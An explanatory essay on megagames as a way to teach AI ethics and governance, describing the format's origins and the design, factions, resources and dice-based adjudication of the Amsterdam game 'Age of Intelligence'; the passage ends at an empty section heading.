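# Megagames for teaching AI ethics and governance: how they are designed and run, and what players learn

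## What is a megagame, and how did it reach the classroom?

A megagame is a live game for several dozen people, occasionally a few hundred, who split into teams with conflicting goals and negotiate for hours while game masters decide the results of their actions. British wargamers developed the format around 1980, and hobbyists spread it abroad after 2014. University teachers have used it to teach international crises, climate change and, since 2024, the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), all subjects that involve many parties and have no agreed answer.

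A megagame looks like a crowded conference with maps. Mendelsohn (2015), in *Welcome to the world of Megagames*, described 300 people in a north London town hall playing *Watch the Skies*, a game about an alien invasion. Commanders stood around six large maps, diplomats ran between tables making deals, and scientists left and came back with inventions. Three newspapers competed for stories, because players had no other way of learning what had happened across the room. About fifty control players in black hats kept order, acting as game masters who each helped a team or table, judged its plans and decided the results. Most megagames are far smaller. *Blog 6*, from Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, describes a 30-person session of *Age of Intelligence*, in which nations and technology companies bargain over AI.

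### What makes a game a megagame

Jim Wallman, the British designer of *Watch the Skies*, is wary of strict definitions. In Megagame Maker's *Defining Megagames* (2016), published on his site, he listed six features that most megagames share: teams, a hierarchy among them, conflict, open possibilities, meaningful interaction within and between teams, and time pressure. He thinks a game with many of these is probably a megagame, and one with none of them certainly isn't.

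The number of players is the least fixed part of the definition. The slide deck *Megagames* sets the minimum at 40 players and suggests the name "kilogame" for shorter versions with 20 or more, while the Amsterdam designers built theirs for 25 to 50. A minimum of about 25 includes most of the games that universities run. Wallman points out, however, that a hundred people playing fifty separate two-player games are not playing a megagame. The group has to be large enough, and connected enough, that nobody can talk to everybody, so players must choose whom to approach and rely on colleagues for the rest.

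Each team usually divides its powers among its members. *Playing Press at Watch The Skies Megagame* (mssv, 2018) describes a 40-player version in which every nation had a head of state, a chief of defence, a chief scientist and a foreign minister, each with separate abilities and responsibilities. A head of state who wants a treaty and a weapons programme must send two colleagues to get them, and may learn later that they agreed to something else.

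Players in a megagame receive a role and some aims, but often no condition for winning, and they may attempt things that no rule mentions. Wallman told Mendelsohn that around the fifth turn players were coming up to him, surprised to learn that they could talk to the aliens, which the rules hadn't mentioned and they hadn't tried. Mendelsohn's own team, playing Australia, secretly paid Iran to enrich nuclear warheads for it, and other players found out almost at once. The control player who dealt with the matter was a nuclear-weapons policy adviser in real life, and he imposed the damage to Australia's reputation that he thought a real government would suffer. Game masters call deciding the outcome of a player's action in this way adjudication.

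Players in a megagame have only partial information, partly by design. Many military megagames use what Megagame Maker's *Describing Typical Megagames (2)* calls a closed, double-blind system, in which the game masters keep a master map out of sight and each team learns only what its forces could plausibly have seen. Noise and hurry also limit what players know. Tsang (2026), in *Large Participation Experiential Learning Activity for Multiagent Systems*, observes that even the facilitators often see only part of a chain of events. A megagame therefore normally ends with a debrief, a guided discussion in which players and game masters piece together what happened.

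### How it differs from similar formats

Later evidence about AI role-plays comes from several formats, and a finding about one may not apply to another, so it is worth distinguishing them carefully.

In Model United Nations, students speak for countries in a mock session of a UN body, follow its rules of procedure and vote on resolutions. Several writers describe the megagame as Model UN crossed with a board game. As in a board game, players hold money, cards or armies. Their agreements move these resources, and the next round starts from the changed position, whereas a Model UN exercise usually ends with a resolution. Diplomacy is still central, and mssv found *Watch the Skies* closer to Model UN than to the board game Risk, since players reached their objectives by talking and seldom by tactics or dice.

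In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss a scenario and say what their assigned actors would do, usually in a smaller group than a megagame. Typically a facilitator reads out a development, the group talks it through, and the facilitator moves on. Everyone hears most of what everyone else says. A megagame runs many conversations at once, so misunderstandings and rumours develop without anyone writing them into the scenario. However, no single observer can follow the whole argument, which makes it harder for a teacher to correct mistakes as they arise.

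Megagames grew out of military wargames, and the two still overlap. Wallman likes to contrast megagames with hobby wargames, where one person commands every counter on the board. In a megagame, he told Vice's *How I Survived a Zombie Apocalypse*, "the pieces argue back". In a Second World War megagame, for example, the divisional commanders under a corps commander are also players, who may dispute or misread her orders. Her main task becomes giving them clear instructions and keeping them willing. Professional wargames also use large teams and umpires, and Tsang notes that governments and firms run planning games of the megagame type under names such as simulation, exercise or wargame. These professional games differ from hobby and classroom megagames mainly in purpose, since an army plays to train its staff or test a plan.

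Live-action role-play, or LARP, is another close relative of the megagame. Players act out characters in person, often in costume and often for a day or more. Wallman acknowledges that megagames have much in common with LARP, but says they differ mainly in their structure of teams, chains of command, resources and turns. He also told Mendelsohn that some players found it hard to accept that they couldn't be the hero of the story. The distinction isn't sharp, though, since a pure negotiation game in which each player represents one historical delegate comes close to LARP.

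### From Sandhurst to the seminar room

The megagame began, in a sense, as a teaching method. Paddy Griffith, a military historian, taught at the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst, where the British Army trains its officers. In the later 1970s he ran large wargames there for his students, and Wallman helped on the control teams. According to Megagame Maker's *In the Beginning* (2017), Wallman's own history of the format, Griffith took the army's command post exercise, in which headquarters staff practise issuing orders without troops in the field, and adapted it for hobby players. In 1979 he staged an imaginary war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact for the television series *Invasion Road*. Andy Callan, a fellow wargamer, coined the word "megagame", and the first game to carry the name was Griffith's Vietnam wargame of April 1982, which had about 30 players.

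Wallman ran his first megagame in 1987, a 60-player game about pirates on the Spanish Main in which each team crewed a ship. It relied more on role-play and plot than the earlier games had. In the early 1990s, Wallman and five other designers built a 180-player game about the 1940 campaign in France and the Low Countries, and their collaboration led to a loose association called Megagame Makers. The format remained a small British hobby for the next two decades.

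In 2014, the board-game reviewers at Shut Up & Sit Down drew new players to megagames with a film of themselves playing Japan in a 60-person *Watch the Skies*. Shut Up & Sit Down's *Podcast #17* (2014) describes the game as "a model U.N. turned up to 11". New York players cited the episode as their inspiration for bringing the game to the United States, according to NYU Game Center's *Watch the Skies* announcement. Mendelsohn went to the 300-player game because of the video, and he wrote that many of his fellow players had done the same.

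Universities had meanwhile been running their own large role-plays. At McGill University in Montreal, the political scientist Rex Brynen built a peacebuilding simulation around an invented country, Brynania. The first run, in 1998, involved about two dozen students over five days; by the time of the article *Ending Civil War in the Classroom*, well over a hundred took part. Brynen later worked with Wallman, and McGill began to hold an annual megagame. The organisers planned the third, on crises in East and Southeast Asia, for about a hundred participants, and McGill University's *DIRE STRAITS crisis simulation* mentions that national security professionals in Britain had already played an earlier version. School pupils became involved at about the same time as the video came out. In *Lessons learned from mistakes made (Part 1)*, McMillan dates to 2014 *ALLIANCE*, a megagame about world leaders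 that he made with a high-school game design class.

Research on megagames as teaching came later and remains thin. At Linköping University in Sweden, the computer scientist Ola Leifler and the game designer Magnus Persson wanted to learn whether a megagame is a good way to teach people about climate change. According to the university, their first trial seated about ten people at tables named after places in the surrounding region. They hoped to have a hundred players in a conference centre in 2020, but the Covid-19 pandemic prevented this, so the team rebuilt the whole game for remote play and held it online that November (Linköping University, 2020). Four years earlier, Wallman had written that nobody could play a megagame satisfactorily online because the tools of the day could not reproduce face-to-face talk. The best-known educational megagame therefore lacked a feature that the inventors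 of megagames considered essential, which is a reason to be cautious about treating all these games as one method.

In 2022 and 2023, Tsang used a commercial megagame about a fleet of spaceships to teach game theory at Carleton University in Canada. The course was on multiagent systems, the branch of AI that studies agents with separate goals. The Amsterdam project, whose members began work in April 2024, introduced AI ethics as a subject. Palha and Webb report in *Blog 2* that the team could find no educational megagames, though their later conference paper discusses the Linköping one. The team learned from hobby megagames instead. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Blog 1* (2024) mentions a visit to *Watch the Skies* in Bristol, and in June four members attended a Dutch megagame about Caesar's wars in Gaul. They first planned to adapt an existing game, but made their own after trying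 two.

### Why teachers expected it to work

The argument teachers make most often comes from the American educational theorist David Kolb, who described learning as a four-stage cycle. A person has a concrete experience, reflects on it, draws a general idea from it, and tries the idea out, which produces a new experience. For example, a team playing a company might hide a fault in its product and lose its customers when a journalist player finds out. In the debrief, the team reflects on this experience and learns that a partner who felt cheated leaked the story. It may then conclude that secrets are harder to keep when many parties must cooperate, and apply that idea in the next game or case study.

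The debrief seems more important than the play under Kolb's theory. A megagame gives players plenty of experience, but time pressure leaves them little chance to reflect on it, and Tsang considers the discussion afterwards necessary for seeing how one event led to another. A class that stops when the game ends has completed perhaps one of the four stages in Kolb's cycle.

A second reason is that games suit "wicked problems". The planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber used this term in 1973 for problems that have no definitive statement, where the parties disagree about what is wrong and solutions are better or worse, never simply correct. Palha, Bouwer and colleagues, in *Megagames as a Methodology to Foster Learning in Higher Education*, argue that no single discipline can handle such problems and that a game with many stakeholders shows students the competing perspectives firsthand.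 Rittel and Webber also held that every attempt at a wicked problem has lasting effects, so planners cannot learn by trial and error. In a game, players can make disastrous decisions without real-world harm and discuss them afterwards.

Players can also behave badly. The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga wrote that play takes place within a "magic circle", a bounded space where the rules of the game replace those of ordinary life. Tsang uses this idea to explain why students in a megagame will betray an ally or start a war. He also borrows the LARP designer Johanna Koljonen's phrase "an alibi for interaction", meaning that the role gives a player permission to try something new. Mendelsohn's Australians had that permission when they bought their warheads. Palha and colleagues expect role-play to help people air disagreements without becoming defensive, because they must argue for somebody else's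 interests. Neither account settles whether players keep what they learn after the game ends. Because students are free to experiment, what they do in the game is weak evidence of what they would do in a ministry or a company.

Experienced teachers differ on how widely to use megagames. In Karlstad University's *Megagame*, Leifler expresses a sweeping conviction that people learn much better this way than from books or lectures. Brynen, who has run large simulations for far longer, takes a narrower view in MIR Online's *More Than Just A Game*. He uses one in his peacebuilding course because readings don't convey how a sensible plan can fail when interests conflict, but not in his course on Middle Eastern politics, where he thinks a lecture does everything better. Brynen's position seems more plausible. It implies that a megagame should help students learn about the politics of AI, where the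 difficulty lies in conflicting interests, and help much less with the content of a law or the workings of an algorithm.

Brynen had worried that introverts would get little from the simulation, but his data showed no loss for them. The students who disliked it were those with a strong need for order. Palha and Webb met one such player at the game about Gaul. He left at the end of the morning because he found it too unclear and improvised.

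### What there is to teach about AI

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that people use to decide how to develop and use AI, and the bodies that enforce those decisions. AI ethics deals with the underlying questions of which uses are right and what developers owe the people affected. The Amsterdam designers drew on two European documents that teachers can use as a syllabus.

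The older one is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines are voluntary. They contain seven principles, or "key requirements" in the group's own term:

- human agency and oversight: people can understand, question and override what a system does;
- technical robustness and safety: the system works reliably, withstands attack and fails safely;
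- privacy and data governance: developers protect personal data and control who may use them;
- transparency: people can find out how a system reached a result, and know when they are dealing with a machine;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system is open to all and free of unfair bias;
- societal and environmental well-being: developers take account of energy use and of effects on work and democracy;
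- accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

Few people would object to any one of these, but they can conflict. A hospital that wants to check whether its diagnostic software works as well for ethnic minorities as for other patients needs data on patients' ethnicity, which its privacy officers may not want it to collect.

The second document, the EU AI Act, is binding. In force since August 2024, it sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, which the Commission explains with four levels. Unacceptable uses, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, are illegal. High-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, carry heavy obligations, including risk management, documentation and human oversight. A third level covers systems such as chatbots, whose providers must make clear to users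 that they are talking to a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, counts as minimal risk and brings almost no new duties. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, which can be used for any of these purposes. Because the category depends mostly on the use rather than the technique, two companies with the same software can face very different obligations, which gives players in a game something to argue about.

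## Who plays whom in a megagame about AI governance?

In *Age of Intelligence*, the Amsterdam megagame, players act as members of governments and technology companies and argue over uses of AI, while a few others play journalists and an activist who keep watch on them. The governments have problems that AI might ease, the companies have technology to sell, and no team starts with everything it needs.

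### From Gaul to the Republic of Zoria

Eight people worked on the game under a grant that ran from March to December 2024, according to *Megagames as a Methodology to Enhance Global Awareness*, the project's home page at Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. They tried two existing games before designing their own.

The first was *De Bello Gallico*, a hobby game about Caesar's wars in Gaul, which four members attended. Kristin Webb played a Gaul, Daan van Smaalen played a bard and Karel Millenaar was a referee, while Sonia Palha stayed outside the game and interviewed people. Palha and Webb's *The Gallic Wars Megagame* describes about 40 players in teams of Gauls, Romans, bards and traders, who played hour-long rounds that each stood for a year. Players had personal and team goals, and a personal letter whose contents were revealed when the lead referee chose. One of the game's designers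 told the visitors that his task was to create a problem that players want to solve. He added that some players will support a plan and others will oppose it, but there have to be other interests in play as well.

In July the team tried En-ROADS, a computer simulation of climate policy, as a role-play. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences' *Evaluation MEGA project* reports 15 to 20 attendees. For three hours, in a single forum, they argued for policies on behalf of groups such as fossil fuel companies and climate activists. After each decision, the software showed the effect on energy costs, air quality and sea level. Palha and Webb (2025), in *En-ROADS*, report that players took a while to get into their roles and became more engaged once they could see their choices change the results. Players also wanted fewer instructions and more variety between rounds.

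Bouwer writes in *Piloting the Megagame at Society 5.0 Festival* that the team considered the climate crisis and the polarisation of society as topics for its own game. They chose AI because generative tools were spreading quickly and raised many ethical issues at once, including data privacy, energy use and the power of large AI companies. The finished game's sealed personal goals resemble the letters in the *De Bello Gallico* trial, and its world council resembles the forum in the En-ROADS trial. These similarities may be a coincidence, since *Watch the Skies* also has a United Nations and many megagames use secret goals.

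The first public test took place on 10 October 2024 at a festival in Amsterdam. The 50-minute slot included an introduction and a short debrief, so the players got through only two rounds. Two teams played companies that developed AI applications, and two played nations with problems that AI might help to solve. One nation had an economy damaged by a history of corruption, and the other had rising medical costs because its population was ageing. The organisers provided hats and other accessories to help players get into character.

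Bouwer concluded from this test that a demonstration can show what a megagame feels like, but that 50 minutes is too short for players to see what their earlier actions lead to. At the start, several players didn't know their goals or what to do with the things on the table, and many thought there was too much text. One suggested a few introductory rounds that each add a new resource. This is a sensible way to deal with a problem the En-ROADS players had already pointed out, that people need the rules to act but don't want to read them.

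Fewer than ten people playtested the game on 26 November, and thirty students, staff and other professionals played its debut on the afternoon of 3 December. Judging by the project's list of activities, the team had never seen the game at full size or full length before the debut, so some of the confusion that players reported may have come from it being a first run rather than from the design.

The two accounts differ on how long the game lasted. Palha and colleagues describe nine rounds between one and five o'clock, or about four hours. In *Age of Intelligence*, a blog post from Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, the organisers call it a three-hour game, also with nine rounds. Both could be right if the briefing and debrief took an hour in total, in which case each round lasted about 20 minutes. If the rounds filled all four hours, each lasted about 27 minutes.

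### Nations and companies

Palha and colleagues give four types of faction:

| Faction | Players | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2–3 per team | improve its citizens' trust |
| Corporation | 2–3 per team | develop and sell AI technology for profit |
| Press | 2 in all | report news and keep its audience's trust |
| Activist | 1 in all | promote the ethical use of AI |

The December game had five teams representing nations and companies, according to Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences. Five teams of three, one control player for each team, the Master Control and three wild cards make 24 people, six fewer than thirty. Probably some teams were larger than planned, or the thirty include other helpers.

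The nations are invented, such as the Republic of Zoria and, in the October test, Etherland. Players therefore need no background knowledge to govern their country, and nobody can object that a real country would never sign a particular treaty. The designers can also give each nation a problem that suits an AI application. But students learn nothing directly about how France or China regulates AI.

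In a megagame with real actors, some players may have little to do. *The Endgame*, an AI megagame that D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley, California, had about 40 players in roles such as OpenAI, Anthropic, investors and the Chinese government. A game designer who took part writes in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that Phoenix had originally included the European Union but dropped it, apparently because its players had little to do. That choice may be fair for a game about who builds the most powerful AI, but it would be odd for a course on the EU AI Act. With invented nations, a teacher can make regulation matter without having to show that a real regulator would have as much influence.

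The missions of nations and companies are partly compatible. When a government buys a health application that works, it gains trust and the seller makes money. The missions conflict over safeguards, because the company pays for them while the government is likely to take much of the blame for a leak. A player in the October test told Bouwer that being "the bad guy" was interesting because it showed how easy it is to argue for innovation without thinking about the downsides.

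Personal goals add a second layer of conflict. At the start of the December game, every player received a folded, sealed sheet that hid exactly what would count as success for their character and faction. Players knew only the general direction. The details seem to have been hidden from the players themselves as well as from their rivals, because one player said afterwards that it had been satisfying to find out at the end which choices had earned something, without having known along the way whether they were right. Players who can see the scoring might work out which two deals bring the most points and ignore the rest of the room, while those with only a general aim have to keep asking what their character would want. However, one player disliked not knowing how well things were going and asked for a dashboard.

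In *Watch the Skies*, conflict inside a team comes mostly from the division of powers. Capsule Computers' *Watch the Skies After Action Report* (2014) recounts a game in Sydney from the perspective of France's diplomat. While he was negotiating with the aliens, France's general booby-trapped an alien prisoner France was about to hand over. The diplomat arranged for Chinese agents to arrest the general. Teams of two or three leave less room for this sort of feud, but a sealed goal gives even two teammates something to hide from each other.

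The Amsterdam game represents citizens only as a level of trust, so nobody plays an ordinary citizen. This makes sense in a game for thirty, because it is hard to give a whole population something to do. *The Endgame* had a three-player team called "The Public". According to *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, the team spent two rounds grumbling and then attempted some sort of coup against the US government, which the game never resolved. The essay suggests casting individual players as, for example, a labour leader or a human rights leader, each with power over part of the population. Karlstad University took another approach in its 2025 megagame on sustainable consumption, where some players were low, middle or high earners who bought goods and travel when a bell announced that the market was open. Their purchases affected how sustainable the country became, so they had a task in every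 round.

*Age of Intelligence* also has no AI player, unlike some crisis games. Companies develop AI as a product that nations buy, and the players argue about how people use it.

### Tables, trust and movement

Each nation and each company has a table with a map, which includes a trust track showing how the team stands with its constituents. A nation's constituents are its citizens, and a company's are its shareholders. Shareholders may not mind a product that treats its users badly until it costs them money, so a company could harm people in Zoria without losing trust unless the Zorian government, the press or a control player made the harm expensive. Bouwer explains that a team's trust level also influences its negotiations with other teams.

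Two more tables are open to everyone. At the research table, teams exchange resources for access to an overview of possible AI applications in different fields. It lists the core technologies each application requires, its potential benefits and costs, and its ethical issues, which the designers based on the European Commission's seven principles and the AI Act's risk categories. A team looking for a profitable product therefore sees the ethical issues before spending anything on development. This seems a better way to introduce seven abstract principles than a handout, though players in a hurry could still skip the ethical issues.

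The other shared table is the world council, which handles crises that affect several factions. According to the blog post, questions came up such as whether a nation would share its advanced AI safety protocols with competitors to prevent a possible catastrophe. A council makes such questions harder to avoid, because a nation that refuses must do so in front of the others.

The designers restricted movement between tables to imitate real-world limits on communication, and every team had to hold its own meeting in alternate rounds. A control player who stayed with the administration recalled that players "went in all directions" to talk to other teams in the even-numbered rounds. If that pattern held all afternoon, teams had five rounds for planning among themselves and four for negotiating with others.

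In only four rounds, a team of three had to deal with four other teams, the research table, the council and the press, so it could never be everywhere it wanted to be. Its members had to agree beforehand who would go where and what each could promise. The rhythm of the rounds also gave slower players a regular chance to ask their colleagues what was going on. It suited control players less well, since some had little to do while their table was empty.

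World events could tighten these limits further. At one point Millenaar, who was overseeing the game, announced that a cyberattack had grounded all air traffic, so teams could no longer send their representatives around the room. Such an event lets players experience a dependence on digital systems that they might otherwise only have talked about. It also takes away the activity that most of them enjoyed, so a game master would be wise to keep it short.

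### Why teams have to bargain

Players hold their resources as physical cards, which represent money, people, energy, data, and what the designers call advantages and complications. Players collect, trade and spend these cards. Palha and colleagues intended this economy to make the factions depend on each other.

The teams started with unequal resources. Advanced economies had more talent and larger budgets for AI research, while emerging nations had to pursue their development goals with limited means. A rich nation can pay for an AI application, but a poor one may have nothing more attractive to offer than access to its citizens' data. Its players then have to decide how much privacy to give up for better hospitals. Real governments face the same question, and it is harder to give a principled answer when the team is short of money than in an essay.

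Palha and colleagues give an example of how a bargain develops. A nation's healthcare costs are rising because its population is ageing. One or more companies approach it, and with help from the research table they come up with a product that monitors patients' health remotely. The product needs two core technologies, the Internet of Things (networked sensors that collect the data) and machine learning (which finds patterns in the data). The company already has one of these, and must spend money, data and energy to develop the other and build the application.

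The nation would get earlier diagnoses and lower costs, but also two ethical problems. Patients have to consent to the collection of their data, which might leak, and errors in the data might endanger them. The company must explain how it will deal with both problems to a control player, who then decides the outcome, partly by dice. Later, Master Control announces that the next round will include a check on the use of personal data, which will bring extra costs. Companies can respond by switching to anonymised data or by developing applications that help others anonymise theirs.

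In this example, no team can finish alone. The nation has patients and a problem to solve, but no product. The company has half the technology and may run short of data or energy, which it would have to buy from someone else. The announcement about personal data changes prices again, because a company that can anonymise data now has something its competitors need. A team that ignored privacy in round three has a practical reason to care about it in round five, whatever its members think of the principle.

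*The Endgame* had no system of resources to impose such limits, so a company could release a new model, or China could launch a cyberattack, just by announcing it. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* criticizes the game for leaving players unsure how much they could do in a turn, and proposes a short list of resources for firms: fabrication, infrastructure, computing power, talent and capital. Phoenix left resources out because he needed a game that people could learn very quickly, and the Amsterdam players' trouble with their cards and paperwork suggests that he had a point. Still, teams that can do whatever they announce have little need to ask anyone else for help.

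Some Amsterdam players noticed the dependence the designers had intended. One liked seeing "how we were all sort of dependent on one another", and another, in the October test, liked that companies could use the data they owned as a bargaining chip. But these are single remarks, and Palha and colleagues don't report how many deals the teams made or what they traded. That would be better evidence that players bargained because resources were scarce and not just because they enjoyed talking.

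### The journalist and the activist

Two teams that have just struck a profitable deal have little reason to point out its faults, and in the October test nobody had the job of finding them. One attendee suggested adding a "public", "activist" or "watchdog" role, and by December the game had both press and an activist. The suggestion may well have prompted these additions, since Bouwer treated the feedback as material for the full version. But the idea could also have come from hobby megagames, where press players were already common. Van Smaalen had himself played a bard in Gaul, carrying messages in verse and belonging to neither the Gauls nor the Romans.

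The Amsterdam designers call these wild-card roles. Players in them stand outside the main teams and can upset the teams' plans. The two accounts of the December game differ on who held these roles. Palha and colleagues list two press players and an activist for the ethical use of AI, while the blog post mentions one investigative journalist, "ready to expose questionable dealings", and an environmental activist who pressed for sustainable AI. The paper is more likely to be right about the press, because one player described making a bond with "the journalists", in the plural. The difference over the activist matters more for play, because an environmental campaigner would attack the energy use of a data centre but might have nothing to say about software that unfairly rejects job applicants. A general campaigner for ethical AI could take up either issue, but with less focus.

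Both roles could move around more freely than other players, which the designers considered necessary for a watchdog. While the teams are in their own meetings, a journalist can ask the Zorians about a contract and then put their answer to the company that signed it. Whoever carries the news also has considerable influence over what the teams believe.

The hobby designers have thought about the press role for longer. *Press in Megagames* (2017), an article on Wallman's site by a writer who has often played the role, argues that its main function is to challenge politicians. Players like to announce how well they are doing, and a press player can demand evidence. If nobody questions them, public statements soon become meaningless and waste everyone else's time.

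The article gives several arguments against having game masters write the news. They know what is really happening and are tempted to give it away. Players tend to read their stories as instructions about what to do next. Game masters also feel obliged to be fair, so they won't harshly criticize a team that has lied, and since they have no aims in the game, nobody can bribe or flatter them. I expect players' tendency to read the news as instructions to matter most in a classroom, where students are used to looking for the answer the teacher wants.

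In many megagames, news coverage has material effects. The Sydney players' public opinion rating determined how many resources their country received each turn, and a slanted story could raise or lower that rating. Adrian Hon, who played a reporter in *Watch the Skies*, writes on mssv that positive stories might improve a nation's public relations score and so bring it money, but that reporters had no direct control over the score, which caused some confusion. The trust track in *Age of Intelligence* is an obvious equivalent, but Palha and colleagues don't give a rule that connects news stories to it, so a teacher who wants the press to matter should decide on one in advance and tell everybody.

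Reporters also need to be believed. Early in the Sydney game the press wrongly reported that France had invaded Kazakhstan, and according to Capsule Computers the players stopped paying attention to them. Wallman's site recommends that the press write like a serious newspaper, because players can laugh off a tabloid. The Amsterdam mission for the press is to maintain the audience's trust, which gives journalists a motive to check their stories, at least if somebody tracks that trust.

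Hon's game shows how much a wild card can change. Reporters were allowed to print only rumours about the aliens until a nation officially announced that they existed. Hon and his only colleague had cards that let them look at nations' secret alien technology, and they planned to blackmail a government into making the announcement by threatening to reveal its secrets. If that failed, they would publish every nation's secrets and announce the aliens themselves, but they never had to. The Chinese and British prime ministers agreed to make the announcement together, but the rules forbade a joint statement, so Britain went ahead alone. Its government fell almost at once. Later the US president took the press to humanity's first official meeting with the aliens and used their report to arrange a meeting of heads of state.

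### What a lone player risks

Hon nevertheless wrote that he wouldn't want to play the press again for a while. He and his colleague were doing a job meant for three to six people, and the introductory talk had covered every role except theirs. They had to produce a printed sheet every 40 minutes, so they mangled quotes and mixed up ministers. *Age of Intelligence* had rounds about half as long and at most two journalists. Fewer teams means less news to cover, but a full newspaper every round would still be too much. For larger games, Hon prefers a running blog, so that stories don't go out of date before anyone reads them. In a class of thirty, a few headlines on a whiteboard or projector would probably be enough.

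Hon spent much of his time on requests from nations that wanted flattering stories about themselves or wanted to plant damaging ones about their enemies. He found this work reactive, though he admitted that it mattered to the game. The article on Wallman's site advises the press to ignore press releases except for the odd quotation, because otherwise they spend the day typing them in. The best moment Hon remembered was when he used one piece of information to bargain for more and ended up changing a UN funding resolution.

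Hostility was a more serious problem. One team wouldn't forgive a mistake even after a printed apology. When Hon said he had no time for an interview because he was finishing an issue, the team's representative accused him of bias and sexism. He couldn't tell whether she was angry or acting, and the two reporters considered walking out. He thinks the organisers, not the press, should be responsible for good behaviour and should read out a short code of conduct before play. This seems to me even more important for a lone activist, who has to criticise everyone in the room and has no teammate to turn to when others criticise them back.

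An activist may also end up with nothing to do. The Public team in *The Endgame* had opinions but no means of acting on them, though its three members at least had each other. The published description of the Amsterdam game gives the activist a mission and freedom of movement but mentions no track or table. A confident student might use that freedom to tip off the journalists or shame a government at the world council, but a shy one might spend the afternoon walking from table to table, interrupting people who politely wait for them to leave.

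Designers disagree about whether a press player should work alone. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* favours a single, highly individual media player, as in a *Watch the Skies* game where one person wrote hourly news briefs, because players would then produce the news without the game masters or a scoreboard. *Press in Megagames* favours a team in which some members write while others gather news, although its writer has known very capable individuals manage the role. The case for a team rests on more experience, and Hon's difficulties support it. A *Watch the Skies* listing on Ticket Tailor offers a practical compromise: the eight nations and four corporations have fixed numbers of players, but the media team is "of variable size". A teacher could do the same and add late arrivals to the media team, which would also give the journalists more help.

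The easiest way to improve the activist's role may be to give the player something to bargain with. Hon's cards for looking at secret technology gave the press a threat that governments had to take seriously. An activist in an AI game could hold a similar card that allows one inspection of a company's safety plan. The company would then have a reason to talk to the activist before the card is played.

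## How do the game masters decide what happens?

An inspection card would be useful only if somebody could judge the company's safety plan. In *Age of Intelligence*, a control player listens to the plan, judges it and rolls dice. The game has few fixed rules, so much depends on the quick judgements of about half a dozen people.

### Control players and Master Control

The Amsterdam control players ruled on their own team's actions, explained the rules and kept the team's story consistent with events elsewhere. Master Control, the game master in overall charge, announced world events and decided when to stop. Hobby games often put specialists between these two levels. The guide *Being a control player* lists separate control players for maps, politics, plots, trade and council meetings, all under a single "game control".

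In *The Megagame Control Team (Part 1)* (2016), Wallman explains why game masters are called "control" rather than umpires. He writes that "umpire" suggests an impartial judge of rules that everyone knows, whereas megagame players often haven't seen all the rules and need help as well as rulings. He compares control to the control rods in a nuclear reactor, which speed up or slow down the reaction.

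In *The Megagame Control Team (Part 2)* (2016), Wallman writes that the person in overall charge keeps time, helps players who struggle, moves control players to where they are needed, and settles disputes that nobody else could. He also warns about "shopping", when players put the same question to one control player after another until they get the answer they want. He responds by asking whether they have spoken to their team's control player yet.

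This is easy to enforce in the Amsterdam game, where each team has only one control player. But a deal between a nation and a company involves two control players, who may disagree about it. Wallman's control players meet around a master map and agree on what happened before they report back to their teams. A classroom game has no such map, so the two control players need to talk briefly before either rules.

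Control players can also start to favour their own team, which Wallman calls "going native". He wants them to be neutral advocates who explain what their players were trying to do but don't try to win for them. When a reader asked whether control players might as well be players with goals of their own, Wallman said his group had tried it and it never ended well.

Control players also play characters who have no player of their own. In a game about the 1940 campaign, one of them told the player playing Churchill that the King wanted to discuss the war, which was going badly, and then played the King in an awkward interview. The player later admitted he had been nervous. In *Age of Intelligence*, which represents citizens and shareholders only as a level of trust, a control player could similarly play a patient whose records have leaked. The team would probably remember that longer than a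 fall in the trust level.

How far control players should guide a team is harder to settle. In *Being Control* (2016), Wallman says they can advise players who are stuck, but only by offering several realistic options, and that players must be free to make mistakes. One Amsterdam control player found it "quite a heavy job to steer the group in the right directions", which sounds like more guidance than Wallman would want. Another most enjoyed moving on from explaining the rules to suggesting ways the story might develop, which is closer to his advice. Teachers may find it especially hard to hold back because they often hope to hear a particular answer.

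### From a plan to a result

In *Age of Intelligence*, players tell their control player what they intend to do. According to Palha and colleagues, the control player then considers how good and plausible the plan is, whether it suits the players' roles, and what resources they are committing. A dice roll settles the result. The designers wanted to reward careful planning and staying in role while keeping some uncertainty.

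Palha and colleagues don't give a scale for turning a judgement into odds, but the control player could use a simple one by naming a total that the team must reach on two ordinary dice. For example, a strong plan that needs 5 or more would succeed 83% of the time, a middling plan that needs 7 or more would succeed 58% of the time, and a weak plan that needs 9 or more would succeed 28% of the time.

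These odds favour preparation, but a strong plan still fails one time in six. If five teams each tried one strong plan per round for nine rounds, seven or eight of the 45 plans would fail. The control player should make clear that these failures are bad luck, or students may conclude that preparing was pointless. Two control players who disagree by a single point also give teams noticeably different odds, since raising the target from 7 to 8 lowers the chance of success from 58% to 42%.

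Some rulings require a lot of judgement, such as the one on the remote health-monitoring product. By the time the company reaches its control player, it has found a buyer and paid for the technology, but it still has to answer the concerns about privacy and data governance (consent and leaks) and technical robustness and safety (faulty data).

If the company promises to take both concerns seriously but spends nothing more, a control player might reasonably ask for a 9. A plan might need only a 5 if patients sign up through their own doctor, the records stay in the country, a nurse checks each alarm before anyone changes a treatment, and the company hands over another money card to pay the nurse.

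The control player could also roll once for privacy and once for safety. With a target of 5 for each roll, both succeed 69% of the time, and exactly one fails 28% of the time. The mixed result may be the best for teaching. If the monitoring works but the records leak, the government has healthier citizens who trust it less, and students can see that satisfying one principle doesn't satisfy another.

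The later check on personal data means players have to keep dealing with privacy. The health company can't easily anonymise all its data, because a doctor can't respond to an alarm without knowing which patient it is for. It could anonymise the records it uses to improve its software, but probably not the monitoring data, and it would have to explain the difference to its control player.

One participant felt most engaged when "making the argument for a plan before control", because everything the team had discussed then had to make sense and be convincing. This is only one player's recollection, but it suggests that players can learn from the ruling process before anyone rolls the dice. A control player who asks a question or two before ruling, such as who will check the alarms at night, gives the team a chance to find the gap in its plan.

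### When other players are involved

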